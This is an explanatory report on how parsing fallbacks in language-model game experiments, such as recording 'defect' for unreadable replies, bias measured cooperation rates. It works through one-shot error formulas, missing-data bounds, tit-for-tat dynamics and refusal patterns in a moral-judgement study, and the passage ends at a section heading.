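# Parsing fallbacks in language-model game experiments: how replacing unreadable replies with a fixed action biases measured cooperation and other choices

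## How a model's reply becomes a recorded choice

A parsing fallback is a rule in an experiment's software that supplies a choice when the software cannot find one in a language model's reply. The software needs such a rule because the model replies in text, while an experiment on cooperation records one action from a short list. The fallback is often a preset action, such as "defect", so the data include moves that no model made.

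Researchers have language models play the prisoner's dilemma for different reasons. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had three models play 100-round games to learn which social norms the models' behaviour reflects. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated an earlier experiment with models in place of the human volunteers to test whether models can stand in for people.

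### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version of the story behind the game's name. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. Both get early parole if they both confess, and token sentences on a lesser charge if they both stay silent. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Game theorists call silence "cooperation" and confession "defection".

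Experiments replace the prison terms with points. The table gives the payoffs that *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) calls "conventional", with player A's points first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they earn 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have earned by cooperating. Any four payoffs produce this dilemma if the temptation to defect alone (5) is higher than the reward for joint cooperation (3), which is higher than the punishment for joint defection (1), which is higher than the payoff for cooperating alone (0). Some experiments relax this order slightly.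 Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues use payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0, so a player facing a defector earns nothing with either move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls games with this tie weak prisoner's dilemmas.

In one-shot play, the two players each choose once. In repeated play, they choose over many rounds and learn the other's move after each one, so they can reward or punish earlier moves. The best-known rule for repeated play, tit-for-tat, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

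The usual summary of play is the cooperation rate, the share of moves that are "cooperate". Fontana and colleagues compute it for each round across a hundred repetitions of a game and then average over the rounds. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compute the share of players in a network who cooperate in a given round. Both formulas count recorded actions, so an action that the software supplied counts as much as one that a model chose.

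### One decision, step by step

Each decision begins with a prompt, the text that the program sends to the model. Fontana and colleagues' prompt has three parts. The first is fixed and contains the two permitted actions, the payoffs, the number of rounds and the objective, which is to collect as many points as possible in the long run. The second lists what each player did and collected in the latest rounds, along with the running totals. The third is an instruction to answer in JSON, with the fields "action" and "reason".

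JSON is a plain-text format for passing data between programs. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines a JSON object as a pair of curly brackets around a set of names and values, such as `{"action": "Cooperate"}`. It also defines a JSON text as one value with only white space around it.

The model then returns its reply, meaning the full text returned for one request for a decision. A parser, the code that extracts an action from a reply, finds the "action" field and takes its value. The program compares that value with the list of permitted actions. A reply can be valid JSON and still fail this check, for example because the value is "Wait", or because it is "cooperate" and the program accepts only "Cooperate". A reply is unparseable if the parser in use extracts no permitted action from it, and an empty reply counts as unparseable. A different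 parser may be able to extract a permitted action from the same reply.

Many programs ask the model again after a failure. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues allow up to ten attempts per decision, and they count both badly formed replies and lost server connections as failures. If every attempt fails, their program uses a fallback, a rule that supplies an action when a reply is unparseable. A fixed fallback always supplies the same action. Theirs, which they added as a precaution, supplies GREEN, their prompts' neutral label for cooperation. A recorded action that comes from the fallback rather than the model is a substituted move.

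Replacing unreadable replies has a parallel in experiments on people, where a participant may fail to press a button in time. The instructions that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues send to their models mention screens and buttons, as if written for a human volunteer, and give each player 20 seconds to choose a colour, after which "the system will choose for you".

Once all players have a move, the program looks up the payoffs and adds the round to the history in the next prompt. If a model playing as A meant to cooperate but its reply was unparseable, a fixed fallback might record "defect". If B cooperated, A then gets 5 points and B gets 0, instead of the 3 each that the intended moves would have earned. In a one-shot game, the error is limited to that round. In a repeated game with a history like the one in Fontana and colleagues' prompt, the model's next prompt lists A's move as "Defect".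 If B plays tit-for-tat, B defects in the next round, and the model then has to respond to retaliation that its own choice did not provoke.

### Five replies and two parsers

A strict parser accepts only replies in the requested format. A lenient parser also accepts replies that depart from it. For example, it may extract a JSON object from the surrounding prose. Published JSON standards give some support to both approaches. Bray requires a JSON parser to accept every text that conforms to the grammar and permits it to accept other forms. *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a parallel standard from TC39, the committee responsible for JavaScript, states that a conforming program should not accept text that breaks the grammar.

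The table shows how one parser of each type handles five invented replies. The strict parser accepts a reply only if the whole reply is a JSON object with a permitted value for "action". The lenient parser discards everything before the first opening bracket and after the last closing one, then applies the same test to what remains. If the parser rejects a reply, the program does not retry and records the fixed fallback, "defect".

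| Reply | Strict parser: entry in the record | Lenient parser: entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Clean JSON: `{"action": "Cooperate", "reason": "We both gain."}` | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Prose, then JSON: `B has been fair so far. {"action": "Cooperate", "reason": "We both gain."}` | Defect (substituted) | Cooperate |
| JSON that breaks off at the token limit: `{"action": "Cooperate", "reason": "If we both keep` | Defect (substituted) | Defect (substituted) |
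| Empty reply | Defect (substituted) | Defect (substituted) |
| Refusal: `I would rather not pick "Cooperate" or "Defect" here.` | Defect (substituted) | Defect (substituted) |

Three of the five replies contain a plain choice to cooperate. The strict parser finds one of them, and the lenient parser finds two. Neither parser finds a choice to defect, because no reply contains one, but most entries in both records are "defect".

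The reply that breaks off hit the token limit, the maximum length of a model's output, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). A human reader can still see which action it chose, but the closing bracket is missing. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues wrote a parser that tries to repair missing brackets and other common faults. Adding a bracket would not be enough to repair this reply, because the text stops inside a quotation that also needs closing. A simple search for the word after "action" would recover the move. The empty reply can have the same cause. Many reasoning models generate hidden working before they answer, and the limit covers that text too, so a model can reach it before writing any of the visible answer.

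A parser can also fail at different points. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025), a study of data extraction from clinical notes, separates replies in which the software finds no structured object from replies in which it finds one that breaks the rules of the format. Refusals and empty replies belong to the first group, and replies with a missing quotation mark or a stray comma belong to the second. In games, a reply can also fail because it contains a well-formed object whose action is not on the permitted list.

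Lenient parsers also make errors. A parser that ignores brackets and records the first permitted action it finds would recover the truncated reply, but it would also record the refusal as "Cooperate", because that word comes first. A rule that took the last permitted action would record the same refusal as "Defect". Neither entry is strictly a substituted move, because it came from the parser and not the fallback, but the model did not choose it either. The bracket-cutting parser in the table also fails if a model repeats the example format from the prompt before answering. The text between the first opening bracket and the last closing one then contains two objects with prose between them, and the parser rejects it.

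Even when a reply is valid JSON, the recorded result can depend on the software that parses it. Bray warns that when an object uses the same name twice, many programs report only the last value, while others report an error. If a reply has two "action" fields, one for each move, one experiment could therefore record a choice and another a fallback.

### How a failure becomes "defect" without a trace

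Code for this job is short. The following lines are pseudocode in the style of Python, a common programming language for such experiments.

```
def choose(prompt):
    try:
        reply = ask_model(prompt)
        action = parse_json(reply)["action"]
        check_permitted(action)
    except Exception:
        action = "Defect"
    return action
```

When a step under `try` fails, it raises an exception, a signal that stops the normal sequence and sends the program to the lines under `except`. JSON software raises one whenever it meets malformed text. For example, the documentation of Python's *json* module shows that the input `{1.2:3.4}`, whose name lacks quotation marks, produces an error message and no value. In the code above, the exception handler (the two lines beginning with `except`) discards the error and substitutes "Defect". The function returns only that word, just as it would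 if the model had written "Defect", and does not keep the original reply, which could have shown whether the model did.

The handler also catches many errors besides bad JSON. If the model calls its field "choice" instead of "action", the lookup fails and the result is "Defect". A server timeout has the same result. If every request in a run failed, for instance because of an expired access key, the run would still finish normally and produce a complete set of results showing the model defecting in every round.

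A fallback can be written so that substituted moves remain identifiable. The one in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' program fills the "reasoning" field with an error message about defaulting to GREEN, and the program logs the answers, so anyone with the log can count the substitutions.

### What can replace an unparseable reply

A programmer who has to handle an unparseable reply can choose among several rules, and published experiments differ in which they use.

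- A fixed action. The program records the same move every time. The choice of move settles the direction of the error: "defect" makes a model look less cooperative, unless it would have defected anyway, and "cooperate" does the reverse.
- A random action. The program draws a move, usually with equal chances. This favours neither action by design, but it adds noise, and it pulls any model with a strong tendency towards the middle.
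- The previous action. The program repeats the player's last move. The rule needs a separate provision for the first round, and it can copy a move that was itself a substitute.
- Exclusion of the move. The program marks the decision as missing and leaves it out of the analysis. That is simple in a one-shot game. In a repeated game the other player is still waiting for an outcome, so the experimenter must also decide whether to skip the round, replay it or score it in some other way.
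- An end to the game. The program stops and keeps or discards the rounds so far. No invented move reaches the other player, but models that often fail then contribute fewer or shorter games.

Exclusion and termination are alternatives to a fallback because they supply no action. They can also bias the result. If a model's replies fail more often when it is likely to defect, for example because its reasoning is longer in those rounds and hits the token limit, leaving out the failures raises its apparent cooperation.

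Three rates show how these rules affect the results for a cell, which is one combination of model and experimental condition, such as one model playing against tit-for-tat. The fallback rate is the share of the cell's decisions that are substituted moves. The as-recorded rate is how often an action appears among all recorded moves, including substituted ones. The valid-response rate is how often the action appears among only the moves the model is judged to have made itself.

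The five invented replies can be treated as one cell. With the strict parser, the fallback rate is four in five and the as-recorded cooperation rate is 20 per cent. With the lenient parser, the figures are three in five and 40 per cent. If a valid move is one that the parser extracted, the valid-response rate is 100 per cent under both, based on one reply with the strict parser and two with the lenient one. A human reader who also accepted the truncated reply would still get 100 per cent, based on three replies. The parser that searches for words would also extract a move from the misread refusal, which a human reader would throw out. A valid-response rate therefore means little unless the experimenter states what counts as valid.

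## How far a fixed fallback can shift a result

In a one-shot game, a fallback can move a cell's cooperation rate by no more than the fallback rate. If 5 per cent of the moves are substitutes, the recorded rate is within 5 percentage points of the rate the model would have shown if every reply had been readable. This limit doesn't hold in a repeated game, because one substituted defection can change the moves in every later round.

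### The error in a one-shot game

Let f be the fallback rate of a cell, and let p be the cooperation rate among the replies that the parser could read. Let u be the cooperation rate that the failed replies would have shown if they had been readable too. Let d stand for the fallback, with 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect". The record mixes readable replies with substitutes, so the as-recorded rate is

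(1 − f)p + fd.

The experimenter wants the rate over all the replies, which is

(1 − f)p + fu.

A fixed fallback shifts the measured cooperation rate by f(d − u), where f is the share of replies that are unreadable, u is the share of those in which the model chose to cooperate, and d is 1 if the fallback is "cooperate" and 0 if it is "defect". A "defect" fallback makes the rate too low by fu, and a "cooperate" fallback makes it too high by f(1 − u).

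Excluding the failed replies gives p, which is off by f(p − u). This error is usually smaller than the one from a fixed fallback, but a "defect" fallback is more accurate when u is less than half of p. For example, if readable replies cooperate 80 per cent of the time, "defect" is more accurate only if the failed replies would have cooperated less than 40 per cent of the time.

The meaning of u depends on the type of failure. For a reply cut off at the token limit, u concerns the choice the model would have written if the limit had been higher. A refusal may not reflect any choice, so an experimenter can count refusals as a separate outcome and apply the formulas to the other failures.

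In a one-shot game, a reader who knows f and d can recover the cooperation rate among readable replies, p, from the recorded rate, R, using p = (R − fd)/(1 − f). For example, a published rate of 0.64 with a "defect" fallback and a fallback rate of 0.20 gives p = 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. If f is unknown, the same 0.64 could come from a model whose replies are all readable and that cooperates in 64 per cent of them, or from one that cooperates in every readable reply but gives unreadable replies 36 per cent of the time.

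### Why the replies failed

Nobody observes u, so any correction depends on an assumption about why the replies failed. Statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on, and their categories fit unparseable replies well.

If a server drops requests at random, the failed replies resemble the readable ones, so u equals p and excluding them only reduces the sample size. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random. A fixed fallback still biases the result by f(d − p).

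Failures may instead depend on the condition. One condition might use a longer prompt that leads to longer reasoning, so its replies hit the token limit more often, whatever the model was going to choose. Within each condition u still equals p, so excluding unreadable replies gives the right rate for each cell, but pooling the remaining replies gives the wrong overall rate. If a model cooperates 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 40 per cent in an equally large second one, the overall rate is 60 per cent. If 2 per cent of replies fail in the first condition and 20 per cent in the second, the pooled readable replies show 62 per cent, because the less cooperative condition has lost more replies. Averaging the two cell rates with equal weight removes the error. Such failures are called "missing at random", a misleading name because the gaps do have a cause. *Delving Into the Psychology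 of Machines* (2025), a study of survey answers generated by language models, explains that an analysis can account for the cause by including it as an observed variable.

The hardest case is when parsing failure depends on the choice itself, which statisticians call missing not at random. If defecting replies hit the token limit more often than cooperating ones, the cooperation rate among unreadable replies (u) is lower than the rate among readable ones (p). Suppose p = 0.8, u = 0.5 and the share of unreadable replies (f) is 0.2. The true cooperation rate is then 0.74. Excluding unreadable replies gives 0.80, a "defect" fallback gives 0.64 and a "cooperate" fallback gives 0.84. Exclusion is off by 0.06 here, and each fallback is off by 0.10.

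Classifying a failure takes some judgement. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats values lost to slow connections, exceeded rate limits and safety refusals as missing completely at random. That is reasonable for rate limits but doubtful for refusals in a game, since a model may be more likely to refuse when it is about to betray someone. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, whether an answer was missing depended on the item's position in the questionnaire, which was unrelated to the answers, so the study could treat the gaps as random in effect. The same argument fails in a repeated game if the model's choices change from round to round.

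Failure rates can differ between conditions. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether earlier yes-or-no verdicts in a conversation pull a model's next verdict towards them. Of 84,088 replies, 7.09 per cent yielded neither a yes nor a no. The rate was 9.71 per cent for questions asked without any history and between 6.29 and 7.38 per cent for the three kinds of history, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Two of the twelve models produced most of the failures, and both tended to write answers like "this depends on". This suggests that the failures are related to the verdict, because a model that hedges is probably closer to the borderline between yes and no than one that answers plainly.

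### A difference made by the fallback alone

Suppose a model cooperates in 80 per cent of its readable replies in two conditions, and would have cooperated at the same rate in its unreadable ones. The only difference is that 2 per cent of replies are unreadable in condition A and 20 per cent in condition B.

| Rule for failed replies | Condition A (f = 0.02) | Condition B (f = 0.20) | B minus A |
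|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Record "defect" | 0.784 | 0.640 | −0.144 |
| Record "cooperate" | 0.804 | 0.840 | +0.036 |

The choice of fallback creates the apparent effect of condition B and determines its direction. With "defect" as the fallback, the researcher finds that condition B makes the model less cooperative, but with "cooperate", the researcher finds from the same replies that it makes the model more cooperative.

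The false difference equals (f_B − f_A)(d − p), where f_B and f_A are the two fallback rates. It is four times as large for a "defect" fallback as for a "cooperate" fallback here because the model usually cooperates, and a fallback shifts the result more when it supplies the action the model rarely picks. A larger experiment would not shrink the false difference. With 500 decisions in each condition, a false difference of 0.144 is already about five standard errors wide, so an ordinary significance test would find it highly significant.

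A fallback can also hide a real difference. If the model cooperates 70 per cent of the time in condition A and 86 per cent in condition B, and the fallback rates are again 2 and 20 per cent, a "defect" fallback lowers the measured cooperation rates to 68.6 and 68.8 per cent. The measured difference is then only 0.2 percentage points instead of 16.

*AMEL* first used a parser that looked for signs of "no" before signs of "yes", so it read mixed or hedged replies as "no". This default was part of the parser and not strictly a fallback, but it can bias a result in the same way. The revised parser counted the signs on both sides and returned nothing in a tie. This moved 1,643 of about 76,000 replies from "no" to "yes", and the main effect grew from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations because the old default had inflated the share of "no" in the comparison condition.

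### Worst-case bounds

The two fallback rows of the table also bound the true cooperation rate. The "defect" fallback gives the lowest possible rate, which would be correct if every failed reply had been a defection (u = 0). The "cooperate" fallback gives the highest possible rate, which would be correct if every failed reply had been cooperation (u = 1). The true rate is therefore between 0.784 and 0.804 for condition A, and between 0.640 and 0.840 for condition B.

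Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives this interval for any event when some outcomes are missing. In this report's notation, it runs from (1 − f)p to (1 − f)p + f, so its width is f, the fallback rate. It requires no assumption about why the replies failed. Because the number of failures grows in proportion to the number of games, only a lower fallback rate or an added assumption can narrow the interval, not a larger sample.

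Exclusion makes one such assumption, that u equals p, which reduces the interval to the single value p. Manski shows that the data cannot refute an assumption of this kind, because testing it would require the missing outcomes. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In a game experiment, if the interval is narrow enough to support the paper's claim, the reader does not need to know what choices the failed replies would have contained.

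The difference in cooperation between the two conditions, B minus A, could lie anywhere from 0.640 − 0.804 = −0.164 to 0.840 − 0.784 = +0.056. The low end assumes that the unreadable replies were all defections in B and all cooperation in A, and the high end assumes the reverse. The width of this range, 0.22, is the sum of the two fallback rates. The table's differences, −0.144 and +0.036, span a narrower range because each uses the same fallback in both conditions. An experimenter who runs the analysis twice, once with each fallback throughout, will therefore understate the uncertainty about the comparison.

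*AMEL* used opposite substitutions in this way, first to shrink the effect as far as possible and then to inflate it. The headline effect of 0.17 standard deviations fell to 0.025 in the first case and rose to 0.32 in the second. It kept its sign, though at the low end it was only marginally significant. Both extremes are implausible because they need every failure to push the result the same way, but they show how far a small effect can shift when 7 per cent of replies are missing. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models revise probabilities, applies the same test by replacing each missing answer with the value least favourable to its conclusion.

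### Random fallbacks and false consistency

A fallback that chooses by coin toss can also bias the result. It records cooperation half the time on average, so its average error is f(½ − u), which is zero only if the failed replies would have split evenly. In the worked example, it gives 0.794 for condition A and 0.740 for condition B, again creating a difference where there is none. Its advantage over a fixed fallback is that its average error is at most half the fallback rate, while a fixed fallback's error can equal the full rate.

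A coin-toss fallback has little effect on a rate that is already near one half. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play hide-and-seek, a game in which one player tries to match the other's move and the other tries to avoid a match. In one cell, 30 of 1,000 decisions came from a random fallback that the researchers had specified in advance and kept in the results. The model made the winning move 48.2 per cent of the time. A coin toss wins half the time whatever the opponent does, so removing the 30 tosses should change that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

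A constant fallback also distorts measurements of how consistently a model behaves. Researchers often send the same prompt many times and measure how often two replies agree. If a model chooses at random between cooperating and defecting, two replies agree half the time. If 40 per cent of its replies are unreadable and the program records each as "defect", the recorded cooperation rate falls to 30 per cent and two recorded moves agree 58 per cent of the time. Agreement rises to 82 per cent when 80 per cent of replies are unreadable, and to 100 per cent when all of them are.

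The effect is stronger when failures are concentrated on particular prompts. If one long prompt always exhausts the token limit, every reply to it is recorded as "defect", and the researcher may report that the model's choice is stable across repetitions or changes of wording. Two different models that fail on the same prompt will also appear to agree with each other. A fixed fallback can also reduce consistency. If a model cooperates with probability p = 0.8 and 20 per cent of its replies are replaced with "defect", agreement drops from 68 to 54 per cent, because the substitutes differ from the model's usual choice.

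### Two tit-for-tat players

In a repeated game, a substituted move affects more than its own entry, because the other player responds to it. In the simplest case, two models both play tit-for-tat. Suppose that each reply is unreadable with probability f, independently of everything else, and that the fallback is "defect".

Without failures the two would cooperate for ever. The table follows a game in which player A's reply fails twice.

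| Round | A's intended move | A's recorded move | B's recorded move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defect (substituted) | Cooperate |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect (substituted) | Defect |
| 6 | Defect | Defect | Defect |

The defection substituted for A's reply in round 2 makes B defect in round 3. A cooperates in that round because it copies B's cooperation in round 2, so the two players then take turns defecting. The second substitution, in round 5, comes when A would have cooperated. Both players therefore defect in round 5, and because each copies the other's last move, neither cooperates again.

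Every game of this kind moves through three states, and the outcome of one round fixes the chances for the next.

- **Both cooperated.** Both players intend to cooperate again. With probability (1 − f)² both replies are readable and nothing changes. With probability 2f(1 − f) exactly one fails and the alternation begins. With probability f² both fail and mutual defection begins at once.
- **One defected.** One player intends to cooperate and the other to defect. If the cooperator's reply is readable, with probability 1 − f, the players swap roles. If it fails, with probability f, both defect.
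- **Both defected.** Both players intend to defect. A readable reply records "defect", and so does a failed one, so the game never leaves this state.

The average time to permanent defection follows from these chances. Mutual cooperation ends in any given round with probability 1 − (1 − f)² = f(2 − f), so the first failure arrives on average in round 1/(f(2 − f)). It leads to alternation, and not directly to mutual defection, with probability 2(1 − f)/(2 − f). Alternation then lasts 1/f rounds on average. Adding the pieces gives

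1/(f(2 − f)) + [2(1 − f)/(2 − f)] × 1/f = (3 − 2f)/(f(2 − f)).

For f = 0.02, this is 2.96/0.0396, or about 75 rounds. About 25 of those pass before the first failure. For f = 0.05, it is about 30 rounds. When f is small, 1.5/f is a good approximation.

Each player copies the other's previous move, so the game consists of two interleaved chains of copied moves. Each chain begins with cooperation, and one failure switches it to defection permanently. A chain is therefore still cooperative in round t with probability (1 − f)^t, which is also the expected cooperation rate in that round. The next table applies this formula to a game of 100 rounds, the length that Fontana and colleagues used.

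| Fallback rate per move | Average round in which mutual defection begins | Cooperation in round 100 | Average cooperation over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 150 | 37% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 75 | 13% | 42.5% |
| 0.05 | 30 | 0.6% | 18.9% |

A fallback rate of 2 per cent lowers the average here to 42.5 per cent, whereas in a one-shot game it would lower the cooperation rate of a player that always chooses to cooperate only from 100 to 98 per cent. If one of the models is replaced by a scripted tit-for-tat program that never fails, the decline takes about twice as long, but cooperation still falls to the same level.

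### How this differs from ordinary noise

Game theorists studied accidental moves long before language models. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, credits a 1985 analysis by Molander with the point that one mistaken defection between tit-for-tat players "can echo indefinitely". Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that unintended errors lowered cooperation among human participants whose partner played strict tit-for-tat. Their example is a person who cannot answer an e-mail because a network is down, which resembles a model whose reply never arrives.

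Most of that literature, however, concerns errors that work in both directions. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) describes noise as random errors in implementing a choice. Such errors can turn defection into cooperation as easily as the reverse. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) analyzes games in which each intended move flips with a small probability. Any outcome of one round can then lead to any outcome of the next, so the game settles into a fixed long-run mixture of outcomes. Two tit-for-tat players under such noise spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and cooperate half the time. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) estimates that the typical wait before an error releases the players from a loop is on the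 order of one divided by the error rate. A flipped defection can restart cooperation, but a "defect" fallback never turns a defection into cooperation.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a formula that makes the comparison exact for players who respond only to the other's last move. If a player cooperates with probability a after the other cooperates and b after the other defects, its long-run cooperation rate is b + (a − b) times the other player's rate. Two identical players share one rate x, so x = b + (a − b)x. A tit-for-tat player would have a = 1 and b = 0, and each fallback changes these values differently.

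- With "defect", a is 1 − f and b is 0. The equation becomes x = (1 − f)x, so x = 0.
- With "cooperate", a is 1 and b is f. The equation becomes x = f + (1 − f)x, so x = 1.
- With a coin toss, a is 1 − f/2 and b is f/2, so x = ½.

None of the three answers depends on the fallback rate, which affects only how fast the players approach the long-run rate. The programmer's choice of fallback determines the long-run rate itself, even when only one reply in a thousand is unreadable, as long as the game runs long enough.

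A fallback of "cooperate" gives a result as false as a fallback of "defect" does, but the error is harder to notice. It doesn't change the play of two tit-for-tat players who are already cooperating, but it ends mutual defection between two who are stuck in it. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, simulated errors in one direction at a time and found this asymmetry. Accidental defection set off retaliation or perpetual defection among easily provoked players. Accidental cooperation could end a run of defection, but it also left forgiving players open to exploitation.

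Tit-for-tat is an extreme case because it never forgives a defection. With a "defect" fallback at f = 0.02, the same equation gives long-run cooperation of about 94 per cent instead of zero if both players forgive one defection in three, and 83 per cent if they forgive one in ten. Memory of one's own move also matters. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats a move that scored well and changes one that did not. After one substituted defection, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperation, and at f = 0.02 they also cooperate about 94 per cent of the time. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, so the first substitution ends cooperation, on average in round 25. Baek and colleagues point out that grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ in only one of their four responses, the one that follows mutual defection.

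An experimenter therefore cannot correct the results of a repeated game by applying a standard adjustment for the fallback rate. The size of the distortion depends on how forgiving the model's strategy is, which is often what the experiment is meant to measure.

Axelrod describes a known remedy for noise, a contrite version of tit-for-tat in which a player who has defected by accident accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn. This requires the player to know that its defection was an accident. A model cannot use this remedy if its prompt lists only the recorded moves, as Fontana and colleagues' prompt does. After a failed reply, the prompt shows "Defect" beside the model's name, and nothing in it indicates that the model did not choose that move.

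### Why a later correction cannot restore the game

Suppose the experimenter saved every reply and later writes a better parser. In the six-round game above, 5 of the 12 recorded moves were cooperative, or 42 per cent. Deleting A's two substituted moves gives 5 out of 10, or 50 per cent. Reading them as cooperation, as A intended, gives 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent. Without the failures, all 12 moves would have been cooperative. Any parser would read the remaining five moves as defections, because the players did choose to defect, but they did so in response to a move that neither player chose.

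Over 100 rounds with a fallback rate of 2 per cent, correcting for the substituted moves barely changes the result. Deleting or re-reading all of them raises expected cooperation from 42.5 to only 43.4 per cent. Without parsing failures, cooperation would have been 100 per cent, far outside the worst-case bounds of 42.5 to 44.5 per cent. Those bounds are calculated on the assumption that parsing failures don't affect the readable replies, which is true for separate one-shot decisions but not for rounds of a live game.

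Xie and colleagues distinguish live play from fixed-history tests. In live play, the model's move affects what the opponent does next and so what the model sees next. In a fixed-history test, the model answers questions about rounds recorded earlier, and its answer changes nothing that follows. The one-shot formulas apply to fixed-history tests, and re-reading a failed reply fully corrects the error if the reply contains a choice.

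A live game with substituted actions still contains some usable information. The rounds before the first substitution are unaffected, but at f = 0.02 they make up only about 24 of the 100 on average. Keeping only those rounds also gives more weight to games in which failures came late, which may not be typical if failures depend on the choice. The later replies are still good evidence on the narrower question of how the model responds to a given history, because the model did see that history. An analyst could estimate those responses and use them to simulate a game without failures. The simulation's accuracy would depend on whether the analyst had captured everything in the history that the model reacts to, and a history with unexplained defections may be unlike any the model would have met without the substitutions.

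The remaining option is to replay the game from the first substituted move. If the program saved the state of the game at that point, the experimenter can enter the move that the model actually wrote and let both players continue. A model's replies usually vary from one request to the next, so this produces a new game from the same position. It can still show how such games tend to go, which rereading the old record cannot.

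## Which replies fail to parse

In each of four studies that counted parsing failures, the failure rate depended heavily on the model, and often on the question or prompt as well. When failure rates differ in this way, a fixed fallback can create a false difference in behaviour. The four studies had models judge, classify or answer one question at a time rather than play a game, but in each one a program had to extract a short answer from a longer text, as a game program does.

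### Refusals that depend on the moral question

The study closest to the cooperation experiments is *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). It asked 21 models for an opinion of a person who had either helped or not helped someone else. Each of the 43,200 prompts also gave the model's earlier opinion of the person in need, "good" or "bad", and told the model to answer with one of those two words. The prompts varied the names, the wording and the kind of help.

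Their parser reads only the first non-empty paragraph. It records a good opinion if the paragraph contains "good" and not "bad", a bad opinion in the reverse case, and a value halfway between for "neutral". It treats every other reply as invalid. The researchers excluded invalid replies from the averages and reported how common they were.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B often gave invalid replies. Gemma 2 27B did so less often and only for some groups of prompts. The sample replies show that the causes had little in common.

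- Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to choose between "good" and "bad", in one case because it had only "this limited information".
- Phi-4 wrote that the assessment depended on ethical perspectives and personal values, and then began a list of considerations.
- Llama 2 13B gave its opinion and then explained it at length, using both keywords. One reply called the person "bad" and added that compassion is important for "a good person".
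- Gemma 2 27B sometimes returned nothing. In another reply it wrote "and nothing else." on one line and "bad" on the next, where the parser did not look.

Claude and Phi-4 gave no opinion, so no parser could have recovered one. Llama 2 gave an opinion that a person could easily read, as did Gemma in the second example. A parser that took the first keyword would recover both opinions, but it would misread Claude's refusal as "good". A model's failure rate therefore depends on the parser used.

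Pires and colleagues attribute the refusals to the models' ethical guidelines. Both Claude and Phi-4 refused more often when the person had not helped, and when the prompt did not state the costs and benefits of helping. But a prompt that omits these does contain limited information, so declining to judge may be the model's considered answer. The parser handles such answers inconsistently, counting the single word "neutral" as half a good opinion and a paragraph explaining why the model won't take sides as nothing.

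Under either reading, the refusals fall unevenly across the prompts. The study's main result for each model is a set of four probabilities, one for each combination of helping or not helping a person of good or bad reputation. Refusals remove more replies from the two combinations in which nobody helped, and within those, more from the prompts that leave the costs unstated. The context also affected the opinions, so the remaining replies are not a fair sample of the prompts. If a model also tends to refuse when it would otherwise have condemned the person, its remaining opinions are too lenient.

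Llama 2's failures could be skewed in the same direction for a different reason. A reply that calls someone bad can easily mention what a good person would have done, while a reply that praises someone is less likely to include the word "bad", at least when the person in need has a good reputation. A parser that rejects replies containing both words may therefore discard more condemnations than approvals.

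A fixed fallback would have distorted the results more. Phi-4 approved of people who refused to help someone with a bad reputation in 52.9 per cent of its readable replies. If, hypothetically, 40 per cent of all its replies to those prompts had been refusals to answer, a fallback of "bad" would have lowered the recorded approval rate to 32 per cent, and a fallback of "good" would have raised it to 72 per cent.

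Such a change would affect the study's conclusions, because Pires and colleagues fed the four probabilities into a simulation of a population that relies on the model's opinions. One rule, called Image Score, approves of everyone who helps and condemns everyone who does not. Another, Simple Standing, is the same except that it also approves of refusing help to people of bad reputation. With shared reputations, the simulated populations cooperated about 51 per cent of the time under Image Score and about 75 per cent under Simple Standing. Phi-4's readable replies put it roughly midway between the two rules, and a "bad" fallback would push it towards Image Score. A "good" fallback could make it appear to approve of conduct that both rules condemn. If Phi-4 also refused 40 per cent of the prompts about denying help to a person of good reputation, its recorded approval of denying that help would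 jump from 3 to 42 per cent.

The failure rates also varied with the names in the prompts, which the researchers used to suggest different genders and regions when testing the models for bias. For models whose replies often failed to parse, part of any difference between groups could come from which replies were missing.

### Small models, and some large ones

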